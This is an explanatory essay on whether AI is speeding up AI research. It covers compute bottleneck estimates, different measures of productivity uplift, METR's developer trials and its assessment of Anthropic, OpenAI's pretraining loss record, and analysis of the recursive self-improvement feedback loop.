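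Greenblatt replied that a strong form of this view would imply that all past progress is irrelevant to much larger models, although methods such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have carried over. He also suggested that a company with abundant AI researchers could aim for smaller models and run many more experiments near that size. It might use about 1,000 times less computation for training, a loss he equated to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter found this plausible. If research went 20 times faster at the smaller scale, the company would make up the loss in under three months.

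Other commenters questioned the SlowCorp comparison. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, which is too short for a normal training run. One commenter blamed most of its trouble on the mismatch with present methods. They argued that an industry that had always had so few researchers would have automated its routine experiments and learned to finish training runs in a day. A SlowCorp adapted in this way would be a fairer comparison, but the commenter had no idea how well it would do.

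The commenters also doubted that so much extra thought would be useful. One warned that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a large allowance for duplication, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed, on top of the 50-fold gain that AutomatedCorp already has. Another commenter expected steeply diminishing returns to thinking for longer between experiments, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running mostly by running them. Greater speed doesn't answer this objection, because if the commenter is right, AutomatedCorp's researchers would spend much of their 50 years waiting for results they couldn't have predicted.

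Jones's formula allows the 20-fold gain that Greenblatt guesses only if experiments now account for less than 5 per cent of what slows AI research down, assuming that thinking and experiments combine as a harmonic average and the supply of chips is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often spend a large part of their computing power on experiments, so a share that small is hard to believe. Greenblatt's guess therefore requires considerably weaker bottlenecks than Jones finds in the median field.

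### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure those bottlenecks directly by estimating σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. It is related to θ by σ = 1/(1 − θ). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a limit. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of ½.

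Their method relies on prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies choose their inputs to keep costs down, then

ln(computing per researcher) = σ · ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

A company has a σ above 1 if it responds to a 1 per cent change in relative prices by raising computing per researcher by more than 1 per cent. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A σ that high makes thinking a very good substitute for computing.

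They then repeated the analysis assuming that researchers need near-frontier experiments, as in the objection to Greenblatt, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of computing fell when measured per calculation but rose when measured per experiment. A single calculation got far cheaper, while an experiment near the size of the largest models rose in price even faster than wages did. Companies bought much more computing as calculations got cheaper, which suggests that computing was replacing other inputs. But they also spent a growing share of their money on computing, and if experiments are the right unit, they did so while it was getting more expensive, which suggests that other inputs could not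 replace it.

This choice greatly affects the result. The table below shows the gains in effective research effort, before any discount for duplication, when thinking increases a thousandfold and computing stays fixed. Thinking and computing start with equal weight.

| σ | θ | Source of the value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | None |
| 0.5 | −1 | Jones, median field | 2 times |
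| 0.89 | −0.12 | Whitfill and Wu, adjusted price of computing | 16 times |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb–Douglas | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | Whitfill and Wu, raw computing | 330 times |

The third row comes from a robustness check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. This lowered the estimate of σ from well above 1 to slightly below it, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar. The estimate for near-frontier experiments stayed close to 0.

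That estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used to train its models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies behave when that number changes, which is what the estimate is supposed to measure. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The estimate for raw computing uses the same assumption but depends on it less.

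Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI research could accelerate without limit on a fixed stock of chips. For that question, it matters whether σ is above or below 1. They show that if σ is below 1, progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case human researchers could set off the explosion without AI. For the pace of history, how far σ falls below 1 matters more. If σ is 0.89, the upper limit on the speedup is above 300 times, and a thousandfold increase in thinking would still produce well over a decade's worth of research effort in a year.

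### Small changes and very large ones

Even a precise estimate might not help much, because functions that give similar results for small changes can give very different results for large ones. In Jones's model, with machines at a third of spending, doubling their productivity speeds up progress by 23 per cent at θ = −1 and 26 per cent at θ = 0. Few studies of research could detect such a difference. If the machines become a thousand times as productive, progress is 2.2 times as fast at θ = −1 and 10 times as fast at θ = 0. If they become a million times as productive, it is 2.25 times and 100 times as fast.

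These calculations also assume that θ stays the same across the whole range, which nobody has checked. It could fall if researchers ran out of ways to avoid experiments, or rise if they had time to reorganise their work. A different input could become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists data and the computing power for training alongside human labour and experiments, and a shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

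The history of AI research is also a poor guide to these changes because computing has become far more plentiful relative to researchers since 2012, and abundant AI researchers would reverse that trend. A commenter on the slow-corporation post noted that researchers can use spare computing to try thousands of settings automatically, but couldn't think of an equivalent use for spare thought in a laboratory with too few chips.

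## What would have to be measured

When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option causing the crashes, then confirmed a fix. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, so Claude was roughly ten times faster than a person at that job. Whether this sped up AI research depends on how much of the company's work resembles that job, what the engineers did with the time they saved, and whether any research had been waiting for the repair.

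People who try to close this gap usually report an "uplift", the factor by which AI raises someone's output. The same AI can have very different uplifts depending on how output is counted.

### Four notions of uplift

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff put their uplift from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about four times. Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the slow-corporation post, complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. He distinguished four notions:

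- Serial labour acceleration is how many times faster all staff would have to work, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. The speedup covers everything they do, including meetings.
- Parallel labour acceleration is how many times more staff, without AI, the company would need to match what its present staff achieve with it. The extra people would have the same mix of skills and knowledge.
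- Current work acceleration is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- The share of work done by AI is often the share of code that it writes, though there are other ways to count it.

An example from METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, shows how far apart these can be. Suppose a researcher has ten hours to divide between reports, which take one hour each, and code changes, which take five. If the value of the work is the square root of the product of the two counts, the researcher does best by spending half the time on each. That gives five reports and one code change, for a value of √5, or about 2.24.

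Now an AI writes the code, and each change takes only an hour of the researcher's time. Reports still take an hour. The researcher produces five of each, with a value of 5.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on code changes | 5 hours / 1 hour | 5 |
| Current work acceleration | 30 hours without AI / 10 hours with it | 3 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 2.24^(4/3) | 2.9 |
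| Serial labour acceleration | 5 / 2.24 | 2.2 |
| Speedup on the old work | 10 hours without AI / 6 hours with it | 1.7 |

The parallel figure uses λ = ¾, on the assumption that extra colleagues partly duplicate one another's work. The share of work done by AI is harder to measure because it depends on what is counted. The AI wrote all of the code, which made up half of the finished items. But a person without AI would have spent 25 of the 30 hours on that code, so the AI did 83 per cent of the work measured in hours. Someone who heard only that people now do 17 per cent of the work might conclude that output had risen sixfold.

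METR shows that the gain in value normally lies between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do with it. The first figure understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster, while the second overstates it by including tasks that nobody would have done at the old speed. This rule assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and spend their time accordingly. Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living, since people buy different goods after prices change. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics for AI.

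Serial labour acceleration is the most convenient of the four for estimating research progress, because it directly measures how much faster the human part of research is going. It differs from the AI's own serial speed. A model that writes 90 times faster than a person thinks may give the staff who use it a serial labour acceleration of only two.

### From merged code to AI progress

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared codebase, usually after a review. Elsewhere, the same article gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise, so an eightfold increase over a baseline that included 2025 would be larger than one over 2024 alone.

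Thomas Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e²*, estimated what this meant for researchers' output as a whole. Kwa, who works at METR, took 2021 to 2024 as the baseline and assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding. Two further steps, both from Greenblatt, turn his result into a rate of AI progress:

researcher output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5 = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8

research progress = (labour)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45 = 2.8^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.8

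AI progress = ⅔ × 1.8 + ⅓ ≈ 1.5

So eight times as much code becomes AI progress that is about one and a half times as fast.

In this step, Kwa treats research as having two inputs, which are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He assumed AI had not helped with the other work. The 2.8 is a serial labour acceleration, meaning that researchers without AI would have to do everything 2.8 times faster to get as much done.

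Kwa found that the result hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, between researchers and computing, and Kwa applied the same measure to code and other work. If σ is 0.5, code is a poor substitute, and researchers would respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. They could then have merged 8 times as much code only if AI made them 23 times faster per hour of coding. They would spend just 17 per cent of their time coding, which would leave many more hours for other work, and their total output would be 2.75 times as high. If σ is 2, they would spend 83 per cent of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and their output would be 2.91 times as high.

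The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to 8. Kwa's argument also rules out the most extreme bottleneck. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who knew this would at most have doubled their code. All this assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The middle step allows for the computing power that AI research needs for experiments. Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, are his own judgment, and he trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. According to Kwa, the supply of computing is tripling every year, but the calculation sets computing at 1 because companies were already adding it before AI began to help their researchers, so that growth is part of the old pace. Strong bottlenecks would make little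 difference to an increase this small. With the same weights and Jones's θ of −1, research progress would be 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.8.

The last step is there because AI models also improve when companies train them with more computing power, which requires no new ideas. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to this, and that third continues at its old pace while the rest speeds up.

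### How the result moves

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Researcher output | Research progress | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Coding took 30% of research time | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Coding took 70% of research time | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| AI also speeds up other work 1.3 times | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
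| Labour's exponent is 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Labour's exponent is 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Larger training runs give 40% of AI progress | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Larger training runs give 20% of AI progress | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The range of 20 to 40 per cent for training runs comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which attributes 60 to 80 per cent of progress to better algorithms. If all the assumptions erred in the same direction, AI progress could be from 1.05 to 2.5 times as fast.

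Kwa also considered the case where AI sped up unimportant code much more than important code. That lowers researcher output to between 2.3 and 2.7, and he chose about 2.5 as a central estimate. Greenblatt's guess in April, which did not rely on counting code, was a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55. AI progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast, by his formula.

Working backwards through the chain gives the uplift needed for a particular pace. Doubling AI progress would take a serial labour acceleration of 5.3, and therefore 28 times as much merged code. Other estimates are higher. Greenblatt reports that the requirement is about 8 in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's statement in April implied a figure of about 40, because the company said it would need an uplift roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one it had observed. Greenblatt doubted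 that Anthropic could have meant serial labour acceleration. If it did, the company and its critics could agree about how productive its staff were and still disagree about whether AI progress was close to doubling.

### Longer code and unnecessary work

Lines of code are easy to count, but a longer program is not necessarily more useful. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

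Kwa compared the code that ten developers wrote with and without AI in an experiment METR ran in early 2025. With AI, they added about 1.8 times as many lines per task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4-fold, researcher output would be about 2.1 times as high, and AI progress would be 1.3 times as fast. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than about a factor of two in the increase. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period.

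Concise code can also do something that hardly matters. METR's staff have used AI to diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks" when people do them only because AI has made them easy. Current work acceleration can be very large on these tasks.

In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents it as work that would not otherwise have happened. If so, the company had presumably judged the fixes to be worth less than four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of work when measuring uplift therefore overstates Claude's contribution, though the fixes may still have been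 very useful.

Kwa suggests a lower limit for the value of work done with AI. If a person chooses to spend an hour on a task that would have taken 25 hours without AI, the result should be worth at least as much as an hour of their ordinary work. This holds only if people choose sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may write code with AI partly because it is fun.

His colleague Nate Rush thought that these problems could invalidate the whole estimate. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In the table, that corresponds to AI progress that is 1.2 times as fast. Rush agreed that an uplift of two for a single researcher was plausible, but objected to changing one's mind so much because of one measure.

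### Asking people how much AI helps

The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview came from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. Anthropic says it asked them how much more they produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Taken literally, the question is about their old work, which usually gives the lowest of the uplifts, so an accurate answer of four would imply a serial labour acceleration of at least four. METR suspects that people answering such polls think about the work they do now, which would push their answers up. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than fourfold.

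METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings by surveying 349 programmers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before.

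METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. A third did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, which is another weakness.

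Self-reports have since moved even further from other measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) says that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their uplift at about 12-fold in October, when METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold serial labour acceleration would have made the models improve about three times as fast.

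### METR's trials

A randomised trial avoids having to ask people what would have happened without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes the procedure. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, and compared how long the tasks took.

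Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to shorten them by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20 per cent. Outside economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of 39 and 38 per cent respectively, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* (2025).

The trial's measurement of AI tools is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed. The trial is still relevant because skilled people were wrong by about 40 percentage points about work they had just finished.

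METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks by 18 per cent for the original group and 4 per cent for the newcomers. The confidence intervals for the change in task time were −38 to +9 per cent and −15 to +9 per cent, so AI may have made no difference for either group. METR warned against relying on either figure because the people and tasks that AI helped most had largely dropped out of the experiment.

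Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. The recorded times also became unreliable, because developers often did something else while an agent worked.

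In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial reports also holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data, adjusting for the missing tasks and developers with values that deliberately favoured high speedups, and estimated a speedup of about 20 per cent. That is far below what the developers' own reports would suggest, but it applies to the tools of late 2025.

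METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from holding back tasks but would make the work less realistic. It could let some developers use AI for everything and others for nothing, though even more people might then refuse to join. It could also run shorter trials and pay more. All of these designs would measure how long individual developers take to finish tasks, so estimating how researcher output affects AI progress would still require judgment.

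### The evidence that is missing

Better evidence would have to follow the whole path from tasks to progress. It would include:

1. Jones's three quantities for each field of research: the share of tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For the first two, someone has to record what researchers do all day and what it costs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose software that tracks researchers' time, as one of 14 measures that they recommend using together. At Anthropic, such records would replace Kwa's guess that coding took half of research time. They would also show whether researchers had moved towards coding or away from it, which would reveal how well code substitutes for their other work.

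2. Outcomes as well as output. Code, papers and completed experiments are outputs, and AI can multiply them without bringing a cure or a better model any closer. In AI research, a good outcome measure is how much less computing it takes each year to reach a fixed score on a test. In cancer research, it might be how long patients survive. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked in August 2026 at public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent.

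3. A baseline, preferably one that researchers choose before they see the results. The same recent progress looks more impressive after a slow period than after a fast one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The baseline should also allow for changes in staff and computing, since a company that hires half as many people as usual and keeps up its old pace may be getting a great deal of help from AI.

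4. A way to rule out other causes. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), gave four possible explanations for Mythos Preview's unusually high scores: chance, an exceptionally large increase in training computing, new general skills at long tasks, and more productive researchers. Chance would predict that the next models return to the old trend, and a one-off increase in computing would predict that the pace can't last. To test Nesov's claim about serial speed, a company could give one team a model at its standard speed, another team the same model on hardware that runs it 14 times faster, and a third team 14 times as many standard copies. The teams would need equal computing for experiments. Any difference in their results would then come from speed or numbers, because the model's ability would be the same.

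5. Results that each side agrees in advance would count against it. People who expect a large acceleration should be troubled if AI takes over most of the tasks in AI research, trials confirm that researchers are several times as productive, and the computing needed for a fixed score still falls no faster than before. People who expect strong bottlenecks should be troubled by a large gain that comes too early. If a field advanced ten times faster on the same budget while people still did three quarters of their present research tasks, its bottlenecks would have to be weaker than Jones found in the median field.

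## What the record of AI companies shows

METR has come closest to collecting this kind of evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed Anthropic researchers to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

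### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to judge AI progress from the models that companies release. METR also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw data on training efficiency, the computing power used in each area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the amount of merged code, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

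METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it.

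At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Nesov's claim was about decades, so the measured effect is still small by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the change. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

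Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent from the public version, but some of the remaining evidence concerns timing. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covered the findings on its podcast, notes that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

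AI still helped mostly by assisting human researchers. METR's view was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could speed up further by default, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It had little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

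### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR's team disagreed about how to interpret some of the evidence.

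Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate the acceleration. But it also had a reason to understate it, because its safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August, the company publicly reported that the speedup was less than twofold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the August report had understated the acceleration.

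The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the test scores might show a single jump. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he found progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since compute can grow at its usual average rate and still arrive in one large step.

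Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of the evidence that METR could publish. METR had also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and nearly every version showed roughly a doubling. Those checks support the arithmetic, but they can't show what caused the jump that Ord identified.

A slow starting period could also make the acceleration look larger. Anthropic's speedup is smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, which might mean that it was catching up. It appears to have been behind in early 2025, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 on Anthropic's own index and OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored 142.5. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of AI research appeared above, used public data to test METR's result. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but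 came away convinced.

New training methods can nearly double the pace of AI progress without much help from AI systems that do research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a 90 per cent acceleration across the industry in April 2024, when companies were starting to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the earlier acceleration can't explain the new one across the industry. The training methods could still explain part of the new acceleration at a company that adopted them late.

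The result also depends on which tasks the tests cover. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three measures showed the earlier acceleration but a fourth, WeirdML V2, did not. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. The index that METR used mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower. Tests can also understate progress. METR noted that scores on mathematics tests had not accelerated much, even though AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

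### OpenAI's pretraining record

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This is measured by loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text it has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction.

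GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a more recent model, which began to produce major results in mathematics, about 0.76. These losses mean that the models gave the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent respectively.

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in 2026. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead.

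OpenAI attributed most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing and only a smaller part to automation, so this sevenfold figure does not measure how much AI sped up research. AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models, but research that people started years earlier can also produce a sudden improvement once it works.

The earlier period was also unusually slow by this measure. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mainly from later stages of training and from reasoning models. When the company returned to pretraining, the rate of improvement jumped from a very low level.

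Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, show how much the measure leaves out. They appear in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while pretraining loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both reasoning models. Someone who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of the progress in 2024 and 2025, and so would have overestimated how much 2026 differed from those years.

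Ord suspected that the sudden fall was partly due to how the losses were measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that different data and methods make losses hard to compare. GPT-4o changed how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens, which may have affected the comparison. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If the figures were not corrected for this, they would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger, but the change in tokens could not have caused the 2026 fall itself.

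Loss may also understate recent progress. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a lower limit, though nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability near that limit.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment.

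In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build its successors.

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace, and AI may now supply much of that effort. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. However, an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and Kavukcuoglu put no number on the effect.

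DeepMind's October figures are the best company evidence for the sceptical side. According to them, AI wrote most of the code at a leading laboratory, but the pace of progress stayed the same. The large human share in code changes may explain some of the difference from Anthropic, but the companies count human and AI contributions differently, and no outside group has examined DeepMind as METR examined Anthropic.

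### What forecasters had expected

According to thezvi, METR's finding surprised many people who study the subject, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Fourteen months earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that AI agents might match human researchers at challenging months-long projects in under a decade.

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In April, he wrote in the Redwood Research post that Anthropic's staff were very unlikely to be getting a fourfold serial labour acceleration. After METR's report, he said he had been seriously wrong. *AI 2027*, a well-known AI Futures Project scenario that many readers considered too fast, placed a similar speedup in early 2027, a few months later than METR found it.

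The doubling implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated its size in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Growth in training compute had not accelerated, so algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
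2. Algorithms in turn come from labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and combine as in a Cobb–Douglas function, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives a factor of about four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, it takes still more labour to keep up the new pace, so the uplift must by now be about tenfold.

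Cotra noted that this tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, but both figures are uncertain. METR regarded the staff's answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. Cotra deduced the tenfold figure from METR's result, so it would shrink if that result did. If progress were only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord suggested, a much smaller uplift would be enough to produce it.

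### Which links in the feedback loop the evidence supports

80,000 Hours describes how progress could keep accelerating if better AI speeds up AI research. Two years of progress now take one year, the next two years' worth could take six months, and the two after that could take three months. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay described the same series, but with chip speeds instead of measured progress. The series continues only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

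Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined this condition in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He divided the loop into three links and asked what the new evidence implied about each, assuming a fixed amount of computing power.

The first link is the effect of better models on the amount of research labour, adjusted for quality. Davidson thought this effect was much stronger than he had previously believed. Anthropic's models had improved by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and he would have expected that to add far less labour.

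The second runs from more labour to more total research effort, and limited computing for experiments could hold progress back here. In the version of 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, in which extra labour barely helps unless computing also grows faster. Six days later, he said only that the evidence "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". He still thought it plausible that computing would limit the speedup later, perhaps at several times today's pace.

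The third link is from more research effort to better models. Davidson thought this link was a little stronger than he had assumed, because some of the acceleration seemed to come from AI progress getting easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has more reason to think the link is stronger than they had assumed, unless something else, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew faster.

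The softer wording about the second link is better. If extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments, as Whitfill and Wu estimate for near-frontier experiments, AI should not have sped up Anthropic's progress unless its computing grew faster. METR's result is strong evidence against that, provided that computing for experiments did not grow faster than before.

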